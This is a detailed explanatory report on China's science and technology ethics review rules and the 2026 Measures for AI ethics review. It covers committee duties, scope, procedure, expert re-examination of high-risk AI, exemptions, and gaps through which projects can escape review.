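# China's science and technology ethics review system and whether it could cover AI safety

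## The rules, the bodies behind them and how they came about

China's science and technology ethics review system requires universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies to get a committee's approval before starting ethically sensitive research and development. The system covers every field of science. Its general rules took effect on 1 December 2023, and in spring 2026 ten government bodies added rules specifically for artificial intelligence. The Communist Party and government offices that issued the founding policy in 2022 defined the Chinese policy term "science and technology ethics" (科技伦理, or S&T ethics) as the values and norms of conduct that people must follow in research, technology development and other scientific work. The English text is in *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025) from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown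 University that translates Chinese policy documents.

### What an ethics review is

In an ethics review, the person in charge of a project gives a committee the research plan and an account of the ethical risks and how they will be controlled. The committee votes to approve the project, ask for changes or refuse it. The committee usually belongs to the organisation proposing the project, much as a hospital's committee reviews the hospital's own medical trials.

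Medical research on people still has separate rules in China. The National Health Commission and three other bodies issued the current ones in February 2023, according to 顾, 尤 and colleagues (2023), lawyers at the firm Han Kun (汉坤). In *企业或需自设伦理委员会* ("Companies may need to set up their own ethics committees"), they write that advances in AI and gene editing led regulators to widen their attention from the life sciences and medicine to research in general.

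The general rules are the Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial), or 2023 Measures, available in English as CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). Article 2 covers research involving people, their biological samples or their personal data, and research on laboratory animals. It also covers work that doesn't directly involve people or animals but may carry ethical risks for life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. Public order in particular goes well beyond the purpose of medical review, which is to protect patients. An AI project that trains on personal data can fall under the clause on people. Control software for a chemical plant has no test subjects and perhaps no personal data, but it can still need review because of what the finished system might do.

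The 2023 Measures changed the procedure for review as well as its scope. *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考* (周, 孙 and 周, 2024), published in a medical ethics journal, explains the Measures and highlights three new provisions. Research institutions had to work out methods for assessing ethical risk. People with no employer could commission an outside review. The government would keep a list of activities whose ethical risks were large enough to need a second review by outside experts, called expert re-examination (专家复核).

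### From a statute to rules for AI

The rules for AI are based on three earlier texts, all cited in Article 1: the Law on Progress of Science and Technology, the 2022 policy and the 2023 Measures.

Official interest in a general system dates back to 2019, when the government drew up a plan for a national ethics commission. The scientist He Jiankui had announced the birth of gene-edited babies the year before. In 2021, China's legislature amended the Law on Progress of Science and Technology, which is the statutory basis for the later measures. 顾 and colleagues judged that this law and the other texts of those years were broad guidance, with little that an organisation could put into practice.

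The policy came next. On 20 March 2022 the state news agency Xinhua published the Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics, issued by the General Office of the Party's Central Committee and the General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST, 科技部) had released a draft in July 2021 under the title "Guiding Opinions", and CSET's translator reads the shorter final title as a step down in authority. Even so, most of the later machinery is already there in outline. Organisations working in fields such as the life sciences, medicine and AI were to set up ethics committees. Outside experts were to check the reviews of high-risk work, there was to be a list of such work, and anyone doing it would have to register. The Opinions also set five principles:

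- advancing human wellbeing
- respecting the right to life
- fairness and justice
- reasonable control of risks
- openness and transparency

Another aim was to turn important ethics norms into laws and regulations during the 2021–2025 five-year plan. For AI, however, the government issued ministry-level measures marked "trial".

MOST published a draft of the general measures in April 2023. The final text carries the date 7 September 2023, appeared on 8 October and took effect on 1 December. Ten bodies issued it:

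- MOST
- the Ministry of Education
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT, 工业和信息化部)
- the Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs
- the National Health Commission
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences
- the Chinese Academy of Engineering
- the China Association for Science and Technology
- the science and technology committee of the Central Military Commission

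The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and online AI services, was absent.

In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee again called for stronger S&T ethics governance, and in August 2025 MIIT published draft ethics rules for AI. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, counted eleven drafting bodies, now including the CAC. MIIT said the draft applied the 2022 and 2023 texts to AI in detail. Its stated aims included carrying out China's Global AI Governance Initiative and balancing "high-quality development with high-level security". Before the final version, the Ministry of Culture and Tourism and the financial regulator dropped out and the Ministry of Education joined. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026) lists the ten bodies that issued the final text. The title also changed, from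 ethics "management services" to ethics "review and services".

That final text is the Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial), or 2026 AI Measures. Published accounts disagree about when it came out, but the best-supported date is 2 April 2026, with press reports following a day later. SESEC gives 2 April, as does the Han Kun firm, 汉坤 (2026), which links to MIIT's own notice. A machine translation of the official notice in b2fxxx's *Chinese Government on AI Ethics* (2026) is also headed "Released 2 April 2026". Trivium China's *New AI ethics review rules include "high-risk" activity list* (2026) gives 1 April. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) gives 3 April, the Friday on which MIIT announced the measures, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026).

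The document was issued before any of these dates. *清风物语*, an integrity newsletter from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, reprints the Chinese text in its May 2026 issue and lists it as document No. 75 of 2026, issued on 20 March. The last article puts the measures in force from the day of issue so, taken literally, they applied for almost two weeks before the public could read them. Han Kun's lawyers also give 2 April as the date of effect, and most companies will probably treat it that way.

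### The 2021 norms and the idea of controllability

The Ethical Norms for New Generation AI are also part of this history, although Article 1 does not cite them. A national expert committee on AI governance issued them on 25 September 2021, and MOST posted them the next day as *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021). They contain six basic requirements and eighteen specific ones for anyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI. The Norms are guidance that encourages developers to review their own work, but they create no review committee and no penalty.

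Their fourth basic requirement is that AI be "controllable and trustworthy" (可控可信), which the committee explained as meaning that people keep full power to make decisions. They may choose whether to accept an AI service, and may leave an interaction with an AI or halt an AI system at any time, so that AI always remains under human control.

Controllability entered binding rules two years later, through Article 15 of the 2023 Measures, under which ethics committees check that the design and use of algorithms, models and systems meet the principles of fairness, justice, transparency, reliability and controllability. The 2026 AI Measures then made controllability a general principle. Five of the seven principles in their Article 3 come from the 2022 Opinions. The other two, protecting privacy and ensuring that AI is controllable and trustworthy, repeat the 2021 Norms word for word. The list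 differs from the one in the August 2025 draft, which CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). The draft includes controllability but lists intellectual property and accountability instead of privacy.

The 2021 committee explicitly stated a right to halt a system at any time. The 2026 criteria for controllability at most imply this right. They cover a system's robustness, the user's ability to control, direct and intervene in its basic operation, and plans for monitoring and emergencies.

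### Who does what

The organisation that does the research has daily responsibility for ethics review. Several public bodies sit above it, and their roles come from the 2022 Opinions and the two sets of measures.

| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| Central Science and Technology Commission | Communist Party body; approved the 2023 Measures before the ministries issued them |
| National Science and Technology Ethics Commission | Guides and coordinates the building of the whole system; advises MOST on important questions of oversight |
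| MOST | Guides S&T ethics oversight nationwide; handles the national commission's daily work; runs the national registration platform; interprets the 2023 Measures |
| MIIT | Leads on AI ethics together with other departments; interprets the 2026 AI Measures |
| CAC | Co-issued the 2026 AI Measures; runs the separate registration that public generative AI services must pass before launch |
| Provincial departments | Supervise reviews in their province; organise expert re-examination for most local organisations; may write more detailed rules |

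MOST's covering notice, *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知* (2023), records the Central Commission's approval. That approval is the only act in the table that comes from a body that belongs solely to the Party.

Responsibility for the list of high-risk activities has shifted from the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission to the ministries. The 2022 Opinions assigned the commission to draft the list. Under the 2023 Measures, MOST publishes it and the commission provides professional and academic advice. The 2026 AI Measures make MIIT and MOST responsible for the list for AI, working with other departments. The commission may still help draft the lists that the ministries issue.

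None of these texts explains why MIIT, an industry ministry, should lead on AI ethics, but the choice looks fairly ordinary given the design of the 2023 Measures. MOST wrote a common procedure for all fields and kept overall guidance for itself. Articles 53 and 54 let each ministry write rules for its own sector, and those rules prevail over the general ones as long as they keep to the spirit of the general ones. Health already worked this way, with the National Health Commission leading on the medical rules of February 2023 and MOST as a co-issuer. AI is an industry that MIIT oversees, and Article 29 of the 2026 AI Measures divides responsibility in the same way, with MOST coordinating S&T ethics oversight nationwide and MIIT and other departments responsible for AI.

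MIIT's own account supports this reading. Its science and technology department published a Q&A, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), whose title links ethics governance to the high-quality development of industry. The department calls the 2023 Measures the general rules for every field and the 2026 AI Measures an adaptation of them to AI. AI activities that already face certain other checks, such as registration, are exempt from expert re-examination, which the department presents as a way to reduce the burden on companies. All this is still an inference from how the texts fit together, and bargaining between ministries that left no public trace may also have mattered.

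The rules are split between two documents, and anyone applying them needs to read both. The 2026 AI Measures refer to the 2023 Measures for the committee's duties and charter, registration and much of the re-examination procedure. Under Article 35, the 2023 Measures and related laws also apply to anything the AI Measures leave out.

The provinces can go further. "Local" in both sets of measures means the department that a provincial government picks, so the responsible office can differ from one province to the next. Chongqing, a city with the rank of a province, acted before the AI rules existed. In *关于印发《重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引》的通知* (2024), its science and technology bureau repeated the categories of the 2023 Measures and added one for activities connected with the management, development, supply and use of AI. The 2021 Norms, a code without penalties, address the same four activities, and the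 bureau cited the Norms among its legal grounds.

MIIT is now trying to involve more regions. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported in May that a trial of the new arrangements would begin in provincial-level regions that host national pilot zones for the AI industry. MIIT told a press conference on 26 August that it was organising AI ethics review and services in several cities (姜, 2026, *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查*).

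### Ethics questions, safety questions and anquan

AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from AI systems, above all through loss of human control or through catastrophic misuse such as help with a biological, chemical or cyber attack. It overlaps with ethics but raises different questions. If a company wants to build an AI agent that plans and runs chemistry experiments, the ethics questions include whether the chemists whose notebooks went into the training data agreed to that use, and who is responsible for a ruined batch. The safety questions include whether a stranger could get a nerve agent recipe from the system, and whether the company could halt it if it began ordering chemicals that nobody wanted. People can largely answer the ethics questions by reading and debating the plan, but answering the safety questions usually requires testing the system.

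Chinese officials do not clearly separate ethical risks from safety risks. The 2023 Measures define an S&T ethical risk as a risk identified "from an ethical perspective", which excludes very little. The 2022 Opinions include preventing misuse and danger to public and biological security under the principle of controlling risks. MIIT's department gives algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes as examples of AI's ethical risks, but it also counts controllability as part of AI ethics. The China Center for Information Industry Development, a research institute with a legal service centre for MIIT's field, went further in *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* (2025), listing loss of control as one of five types of AI ethical risk, alongside infringement of rights, discrimination, harm to society and unclear responsibility.

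The Chinese word anquan (安全) means both safety and security, so a drafter need not choose between them. The 2026 AI Measures use it for safe innovation in Article 1, for the security of private information in Article 3, and in the names of the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law in Article 32. Chinese standards bodies also use it in the titles of their AI safety frameworks. "AI safety" and "AI security" in an English translation may therefore stand for the same Chinese phrase. An official who promises AI anquan may be thinking of a leaked database, unrest that starts online, a robot that injures a worker or a model that escapes human control, and only the context can show which.

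## Which AI projects need review, and how the committee reviews them

The team behind an AI project decides first whether it needs ethics review. Under Article 9 of the 2023 Measures, the team assesses the project's ethical risks, and the person in charge applies for review if the work falls within Article 2. If the team reads Article 2 as not covering the project, it goes ahead without an application.

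### What falls within scope

The two sets of measures use different tests. Under the 2023 Measures, research on people or with personal data needs a review even if it looks harmless. MOST's notice sets no minimum number of people and makes no exception for routine uses. Only the clause on indirect risks requires judgement.

Under Article 2 of the 2026 AI Measures, whether a project needs review depends almost entirely on a judgement about its risks. The article covers AI research and development that may create ethical risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Compared with the 2023 Measures, the list adds human dignity and drops personal data. On a literal reading, a team that trains a model on shopping records must apply for review under the 2023 text but could skip it under the 2026 text if it sees no risk. The team probably still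 has to apply, because Article 2 also covers any AI work that other national provisions already make subject to review, and the 2023 Measures are such a provision. MIIT's science and technology department says the new text refined the scope, but doesn't explain this point.

The 2026 text applies to work done "within the territory" of China, and CSET's translator notes that this phrase excludes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. Under Article 12 of the 2023 Measures, a joint project with a foreign partner that falls within scope must also pass whatever ethics review the partner's country prescribes.

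Neither text defines what counts as a single "activity". A company could apply once for a large language model and treat each later product as an adjustment to it, or it could apply again for every product. The application has to name the expected uses and users, which is easy for a tool that reads X-rays but hard for a general-purpose model, because customers will use it in ways the developer hasn't thought of.

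### Assessing the risk

The organisation's ethics committee writes the method for assessing risk, and the research staff apply it. 周, 孙 and 周 doubted in 2024 that many organisations could do this well. They found that ethical risk is hard to measure and that methods for assessing it are scarce. The official guide they cited was a June 2023 document from the drug regulator's evaluation centre on weighing the benefits and risks of new medicines, which is of little use to chatbot developers.

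MIIT's trial of the new arrangements runs from 1 June to 30 November 2026 in one or two cities from each participating province, according to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*. The cities assess real AI projects against existing guidelines on AI ethics risk and on generative AI. MIIT also wants the trial to produce more than five standards and a database of risk cases. Until a common method exists, two companies can assess similar products differently and reach opposite conclusions without either breaking a rule.

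### Who must have a committee

Article 4 of the 2023 Measures requires an organisation to set up its own committee if it works in a field such as the life sciences, medicine or AI and its research involves "sensitive S&T ethics areas" (科技伦理敏感领域). Other organisations, including those whose AI research or development falls outside these areas, may set one up if they need it.

Neither the 2023 Measures nor the 2026 AI Measures define a sensitive area. 顾 and colleagues noticed this as soon as the 2023 text came out. They thought the duty would apply to companies with a lot of sensitive work to review, including developers of new drugs and medical devices, and that other companies could decide according to their needs. They hoped MOST would publish guidance on which companies it covered.

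The August 2025 draft of the AI rules would have avoided the problem. In CSET's translation, it required organisations "with the necessary prerequisites" to set up committees, so the duty depended on an organisation's means. The final text dropped that condition and referred back to Article 4, which makes the duty depend on the subject of the research.

This change matters most for small companies. Under the draft, a ten-person start-up building a counselling chatbot for suicidal teenagers could have argued that it had no money or staff for a committee. It can't argue that under the final text if officials count such work as sensitive, as they surely would. A large logistics firm that uses AI to arrange warehouse shelves has the means to run a committee, but may not need one under the final text because it may do no sensitive research. Geopolitechs describes the duty as covering all universities,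 research institutions and companies engaged in AI development, which is too broad given the reference to Article 4.

Article 12 of the 2026 AI Measures also softens the rule by letting an organisation that lacks a committee, for whatever reason, send its project to an outside service centre. The start-up could therefore get its chatbot reviewed properly without having the committee that Article 9 requires. Officials may well tolerate this, since SESEC reports that the pilot directs organisations without committees to local centres.

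In 2024, before the AI rules arrived, 周, 孙 and 周 wrote that most research institutes and companies working on AI and similar technologies had no ethics committee. They added that some organisations knew about the duty and deliberately avoided it, but did not say how many.

### Inside the committee

An ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and several deputy chairs. Article 7 of the 2023 Measures calls for scientific experts in the field, people with a background in ethics or law, members of different genders, and members from outside the organisation. In ethnic minority areas, someone on the committee must know local conditions. Members serve terms of up to five years and can serve again. For AI, the 2026 text calls for members with expertise in AI technology, AI applications, ethics and law.

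The organisation has to give the committee staff, an office and money, and take "effective measures" to let it work independently. In CSET's translation of the 2023 Measures, members must give their opinions impartially, keep secrets and withdraw when they have a conflict of interest. But the committee writes its own rules on such conflicts, and Article 7 sets no minimum number of outside members, so six employees and one outsider would appear to satisfy it. The Measures also do not specify who appoints the members or who can remove them, so an organisation could replace a committee that keeps refusing its projects.

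The National Health Commission's *涉及人的生命科学和医学研究伦理审查办法* (2023), the measures for ethics review of life science and medical research involving people, forbid any organisation or individual to interfere in a committee's review or decision. The 2023 Measures treat interference as a violation but have no equally direct guarantee against it.

Even an independent committee needs enough time to review applications. Grant deadlines in China are tight, and 周, 孙 and 周 found that committees often could not examine applications in substance before the deadline. Some committees stamped the forms without reviewing the applications, and some of those projects still had no substantive review after they won funding.

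**Service centres.** Provincial departments and ministries can set up AI ethics service centres with the help of existing organisations. A centre reviews projects on commission, gives advice and runs training. It must have capable full-time staff, and the authority supervises it. The 2023 Measures only encouraged exploring such centres. Under those Measures, an organisation without a suitable committee had to commission another organisation's committee in writing.

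A centre can also carry out expert re-examination, the second review for high-risk work, but it can't do both reviews of the same project. The final text added this restriction. Under the August 2025 draft, a centre could have re-examined its own decision.

Centres get more freedom than committees in how they run a review. Article 14 of the 2026 AI Measures lets them use the rules for committee meetings as a reference, so it seems a centre could depart from the usual quorum. Neither set of measures stops a company from taking a refused project to a different centre, so the effect of a refusal will depend largely on whether centres tell one another about it.

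### From the application to the decision

The 2026 text changes several steps of the 2023 procedure and leaves others alone.

| Step | 2023 Measures | 2026 AI Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Quorum | Five members, with the required mix of backgrounds | Five members, with the AI mix |
| Vote | Two-thirds of members present | No figure, so the 2023 rule applies |
| Time limit | 30 days from acceptance, with extensions | The same |
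| Appeal | In writing, no deadline | Within 3 working days; a new decision within 7 working days if the grounds are sufficient |
| Follow-up | Generally at least every 12 months | The same |
| Simplified review | Two or more members | The same, with a slightly different risk test |
| Emergency review | Generally within 72 hours, including any expert re-examination | Generally within 72 hours; 36 hours for the part before expert re-examination |

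Under the 2026 AI Measures, an applicant first submits a file covering the research plan, staff, funding, how the algorithm works, data sources, test methods, and expected products and users. The application also includes a risk assessment, with plans for monitoring, prevention and emergencies, and a signed promise to follow the ethics rules. The 2023 list covered less about algorithms and more about people, including consent forms and declarations of conflicts of interest. Both lists are open-ended, so a committee reviewing an AI project can still ask for those documents.

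The risk assessment is narrower than in the draft, which is one of the more consequential changes. Under the August 2025 draft, applicants would have assessed the risks of "intended use, misuse, and abuse". The final text mentions only the potential risks of the expected application. Read literally, it lets a team that builds a chemistry model for drug companies describe what those companies might do wrong with it and leave out how someone else might use it to poison people. A careful committee could still ask about that kind of misuse.

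The committee then decides whether to accept the file. If documents are missing, it must name all of them at once. The 30 days run from acceptance, and neither text sets a deadline for accepting a complete file. All time limits are in calendar days unless the text specifies working days.

The chair or a deputy presides over an ordinary review meeting, and at least five members must attend, in person or online. Outside advisers may speak but can't vote. A decision needs two-thirds of the members present, so four votes are enough when five members attend, even on a committee of fifteen. The medical rules require more than half of the full committee, which would be eight out of fifteen. 周, 孙 and 周 think the drafters chose the looser rule to suit organisations outside medicine, especially small ones and those with new committees. Because the two-thirds rule covers every decision, a refusal needs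 the same support as an approval. Neither text covers a three-to-two split among five members.

Under the 2023 Measures, a committee can approve a project, approve it with changes, require changes and another review, or refuse it. The 2026 text leaves out approval with changes. Its phrase 修改后再审, which MIIT's department repeats in its own explanation, means "review again after modification", though Geopolitechs translates it as "approval after modification". A team told to make changes should therefore expect another review. The Chinese list ends with the word for "and so on", so some committees may keep using the older option for small corrections.

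An applicant who disagrees with the decision appeals to the committee or centre that made it. Neither set of measures provides for an appeal to anyone else. The limit of three working days, which the 2023 Measures did not have, leaves little time to answer a technical objection to a model's design.

After approving a project, the committee holds follow-up reviews to check whether the team has kept to the plan, whether the safeguards are in place and whether the risks have changed. It can suspend or stop the project. Between reviews, the person in charge has to watch for new risks and report them. Projects that need expert re-examination generally get a follow-up at least every six months.

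**Simplified review.** Two committee members can review a project if its risks are no greater than those of daily life. They can also approve minor changes to an approved plan, or carry out the follow-up review of a project that hasn't changed much. The 2023 Measures also allow comparison with the risks of a health check-up, but the 2026 text drops this option. The daily-life test works reasonably well for taking a blood sample but is harder to apply to AI. People now meet biased recommendations and convincing fake videos in daily life, so a project that adds to them could pass the test. If the two members disagree, have doubts or reach a negative view, the project goes to a full committee meeting.

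**Emergency review.** Committees must prepare a faster procedure for public emergencies such as an epidemic. The 2023 Measures require someone with relevant expertise to take part, as a member or adviser, while the 2026 text makes outside advice optional. Article 39 of the 2023 Measures forbids using an emergency as an excuse to avoid review or lower its standards.

### The six review headings

Article 15 of the 2026 AI Measures gives reviewers six headings:

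- **Human wellbeing:** whether the work has scientific and social value and its benefits justify its risks.
- **Fairness and justice:** whether the data and design are reasonable and the team has acted against bias, discrimination and exploitation by algorithms.
- **Controllability and trustworthiness:** whether the system can cope with unusual conditions and its users can intervene in how it runs.
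- **Transparency and explainability:** whether the team discloses the system's purpose, workings and possible risks, and uses effective means to make it easier to explain.
- **Accountability and traceability:** whether logs record each stage of the system well enough to trace a problem, and the staff are qualified.
- **Privacy protection:** whether the team protects private data when it collects, stores, processes and uses them.

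The August 2025 draft had no separate heading for privacy and covered wellbeing in a general paragraph at the end. Several of its points were instructions, for example to adopt robust design. The final version turns them into questions for the reviewers.

The Measures set no pass mark for any of the six headings, so two committees could look at the same error rates for men and women and disagree about whether the model is fair. The MIIT department also wants committees to check that emergency plans are workable, but the Measures set no standard test for that either.

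### A triage model, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a large city hospital and a software company want to build a model that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The hospital supplies five years of patient records and the company trains the model. Nurses will see the ranking and make the final decision.

The project is clearly within scope. It uses personal data, which the 2023 Measures cover, and a bad ranking could delay treatment, which is a risk to life and health under the 2026 text. The medical rules also apply because they cover research that uses health records. 顾 and colleagues expected the general and medical rules to apply together, with the medical rules probably taking priority.

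Removing the patients' identities would not exempt the project from review. The medical rules exempt research on anonymised data only if the work causes no physical harm and involves neither sensitive personal information nor commercial interests, and the company plans to sell the model. The committee will also want to know how the partners plan to handle consent. Article 33 of the medical rules calls for signed consent before research begins, which may be hard to get because many of these patients went home years ago.

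The hospital already has a medical ethics committee, as its size requires. 周, 孙 and 周 argue that a hospital with a committee that works well generally doesn't need a second one, if the existing committee covers the points in both sets of rules. This hospital's committee has eleven members and has recently added an AI specialist. The company remains responsible for its own part of the work, but Article 18 of the 2026 AI Measures allows it to recognise the hospital's review if the two agree. The hospital must also sign an agreement that limits how the company uses the records, and check that the company disposes of them properly afterwards.

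The dates could run like this:

- **Monday 2 November 2026:** The project leader submits the file, including the data agreement, the test plan and the risk assessment.
- **Monday 9 November:** The committee accepts the file and chooses the ordinary procedure. It now has until 9 December to decide.
- **Tuesday 1 December:** Seven members meet. They find that the records include few patients over 80 and that the plan doesn't explain how a nurse overrides the ranking. Six vote for changes and another review. Five votes would satisfy the 2023 Measures, but the medical rules need six of the eleven.
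- **Friday 4 December:** The time for an appeal runs out. If the leader had appealed that day on good grounds, the committee would have had until 15 December to decide again. The leader prefers to fix the plan.
- **Monday 14 December:** The committee accepts the revised file. Neither text gives a separate time limit for a second review, but a new period of 30 days would end on 13 January.
- **Friday 8 January 2027:** The committee approves the project. Before work starts, the partners and the committee upload the details to the national medical research system.
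- **By 8 January 2028:** The committee carries out its first follow-up review.

How the committee reviews later changes would depend on the change. Two members could approve larger type on the nurses' screen. If the company wanted to use the model for children, the full committee would probably need to meet, because the risks might be quite different. If a new respiratory disease filled the emergency department in February 2027, the committee could review an urgent update in about three days.

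The committee also has to decide whether the project is on the re-examination list. Because nurses make each decision, the committee could reasonably conclude that the model isn't "highly autonomous". That conclusion would be hard to defend if the company later removed the nurses' confirmation to save time.

### How a project can miss review

The company could instead call much the same software a queue-management tool and treat the work as ordinary engineering. The hospital removes names from the records, and staff can move patients up or down the queue. On this basis, the project leader writes a one-page assessment finding no ethical risk and never applies to a committee for review.

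A fair assessment would find a possible risk to life and health, because the software affects how long a sick person waits. The leader's assessment is partly defensible, since a queue tool does sound ordinary and removing names does protect patients. But nobody else has to read it. Neither set of measures requires the leader to send a finding of "no risk" to the committee, or even to keep a copy. A committee could add both requirements, since it writes the organisation's assessment method, and this seems like an easy way to catch doubtful cases.

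A project leader who does apply can still get a lighter review by presenting the work as low-risk. This at least leaves a record, because the 2023 Measures require decisions made under the simplified procedure to include the reasons for using it. Someone can later compare those reasons with what the product became.

Researchers have plenty of incentive to read the rules narrowly. 周, 孙 and 周 called it unrealistic to rely on researchers and institutions to report the high-risk projects that need a second review. They wrote that project leaders often avoid reviews, whether on purpose or not, and that their organisations may report work late or miss it altogether. Their point applies at least as strongly to the first assessment, which sends projects to the committee.

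Several checks could reveal the omission in the queue tool's case. If the hospital's doctors wrote a paper about the tool, a journal would have to confirm that a committee had approved the research. An inspector could look for the project in the national medical research system and find no entry. The hospital's lawyers might ask for the approval before letting patient records leave the hospital. All these checks come from the medical rules, and they work only if someone recognises the tool as medical research.

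An AI product developed without a hospital faces fewer checks. A company that builds a model to screen job applicants may never publish a paper or need a partner's data. According to Geopolitechs' introduction, companies must submit proof of ethics review when they register an algorithm, which would catch some of these cases, but the translated articles below it contain no such requirement. Registration under the ethics rules wouldn't reveal the product either, since it covers committees and high-risk projects. The first outsider to ask for the approval could be an official investigating a rejected applicant's complaint, and by then the company may have only its own assessment, or no record at all.

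## The second review by outside experts for high-risk AI

After its own committee approves an AI project on the re-examination list, a ministry or a province must have outside experts check the committee's work before the project can go ahead.

### The AI entries on the list

The list in the 2023 Measures has seven entries, and four of them concern biology and medicine:

- creating new species that could strongly affect health, values or the environment
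- putting human stem cells into animal embryos and growing them into animals
- basic research that alters the genes of human germ cells, fertilised eggs or early embryos
- clinical studies of invasive brain-computer interfaces for neurological and mental illness

The other three concern AI, and the 2026 AI Measures repeat them in substance as a separate list. Chatbots and AI agents spread widely in the years between the two lists, but the drafters added no entry for them. MIIT and MOST can change the AI list when they see a need.

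A laboratory knows whether it is putting human stem cells into a pig embryo, but the AI entries are harder to apply because they depend on how strongly a system affects people or how much it decides on its own. Article 5 of the 2023 Measures leaves that judgement to the organisation's own ethics committee, and neither text sets a threshold.

**Human-machine integration systems.** This entry covers the development of systems that join people and machines (人机融合系统) and have a fairly strong effect on behaviour, emotions, life and health. It plausibly includes a powered exoskeleton that anticipates its wearer's movements, or a headset that reads brain signals and tries to improve the user's mood. A companion chatbot is a harder case because typing messages to it isn't "integration" in the ordinary sense. But a chatbot can affect a lonely person's emotions, and Xinhua named emotional dependence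 as one of the growing risks behind MIIT's pilot.

The Chinese wording, which MIIT's science and technology department repeats, joins the effects with "and". CSET and *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (Zhu, 2026) both translate it as "or". That is probably the right reading, since a device that endangers its wearer's health should be on the list even if it doesn't affect emotions.

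**Systems that can mobilise public opinion.** This entry covers algorithm models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion and guide social consciousness. A big video platform's recommendation feed seems to fit, as does a tool that writes and posts thousands of political messages. Coverage depends on what a system can do, even if its developer intends no harm.

It is unclear whether audience size affects which AI systems are on the list for second review. Almost any large language model can write a persuasive appeal. If that ability is enough, a university's research model belongs on the list even if only a few people use it. If audience size also counts, a small product could end up on the list by becoming popular long after its ethics committee approved it.

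**Highly autonomous decision systems** are on the list if they are for settings with risks to safety or personal health. Driverless cars and surgical robots that operate alone are clear examples. MOST's *人工智能医学影像研究伦理指引* (2026), an ethics guideline for research on AI medical imaging, describes imaging tools as mainly helping doctors with diagnosis and treatment. Such tools are probably off the list because, as with the triage model, a person still makes each decision.

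The word for "safety" here, anquan, also means "security", so the entry could also cover security software that shuts down parts of a hospital's network by itself. A general-purpose agent is harder to fit under the entry, because the system must be "for" (面向) a risky setting. A company could sell an agent for office work and stay off the list, even if a customer later connected it to laboratory equipment. The customer's own work might then need re-examination, but only if connecting the equipment counts as research and development, because all three entries cover only research and development.

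### From the committee to the expert panel

The organisation applies for re-examination after its committee or a service centre has passed the project, so the experts see only approvals.

Under Article 22 of the 2026 AI Measures, companies owned by the central government, known as central enterprises, apply to the relevant ministry, as do universities, research institutes and hospitals directly under central bodies. All other organisations apply to the province, including private AI companies, however powerful their models are. If several organisations share a project, the lead organisation applies.

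The applicant sends the original project file and the committee's opinion. The ministry or province then sets up a panel of at least five experts, including respected specialists in the field and people with a background in ethics or law. Nobody from the committee that approved the project may take part, and the experts must declare any direct interest.

The panel can only approve or disapprove, and its opinion needs the support of two-thirds of all its experts. A panel of five therefore needs four votes, even if one expert is absent. An ethics committee counts only the members present, so absences could make it harder for the panel to reach an opinion than for a committee.

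The ministry or province must reply within 30 days of receiving the application. The 2023 Measures qualified this deadline with the word "generally", which the 2026 text omits. According to a summary reposted by GMT8 Press, the tasks in MIIT's pilot include organising expert reviews of high-risk AI, which gives the participating regions some practice.

The committee bases its final decision on the experts' opinion. Neither text explicitly makes that opinion binding on the committee. But the 2023 Measures make it a violation to carry out a listed project that hasn't passed both reviews, so the committee can't simply overrule a refusal.

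After final approval, the organisation has 30 days to register the project on MOST's national ethics platform, along with its plan and the outcome of both reviews. The committee alone carries out the six-monthly follow-up reviews. The experts return only if the risks change significantly, in which case the project needs a new committee review and expert re-examination.

### What the experts judge

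The panel judges whether the committee's opinion is compliant and reasonable. A compliant opinion follows Chinese law and the ethics requirements. For the opinion to be reasonable, the committee must have assessed the possible risks and the safeguards fully and appropriately.

Article 29 of the 2023 Measures also directs the experts to consider the needs of technological development and the state of Chinese science. This could help experts who know that a certain test is not yet possible, but it could also help a panel that wants to approve a risky project because China is behind in that field.

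The expert panel doesn't have to run the AI system, repeat a test or write a new risk assessment. Suppose a committee approves an autonomous delivery drone because its developer reports 500 flights without a crash. The experts can ask the developer how it chose those flights, but the Measures give them no explicit right to fly the drone. If the developer left out every flight in strong wind, the panel could miss the omission, as the committee did.

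Article 29 also lets the experts examine anything else they consider necessary, and a determined panel could refuse to approve the drone without a test in strong wind. The rules allow this kind of technical review, but a panel can meet its duties by reading the file.

### When a project can skip the panel

Under Article 34 of the 2023 Measures, a listed project doesn't need re-examination if the state already controls the activity through an approval procedure or something similar, and compliance with ethical requirements is part of that control.

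Article 26 of the 2026 AI Measures adapts this exemption to AI. It adds registration to the controls that can count toward the exemption and names three areas: generative AI, recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis (AI-made or AI-altered media such as face swaps). All three already had their own rules before the 2023 Measures took effect (Latham & Watkins, *中国人工智能监管新规*, a 2023 client alert on China's new AI rules).

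CnTechPost's *China tightens AI oversight with new ethics review and service rules* (2026) says an activity that has already received regulatory approval in a relevant area can be "directly exempted". The exemption is narrower in the Chinese text in 清风物语, which keeps the condition about ethical requirements and says only that re-examination "may" be dropped (可不再开展). The text doesn't specify who decides, so a company might claim the exemption on its own reading, and a cautious province might still insist on a panel.

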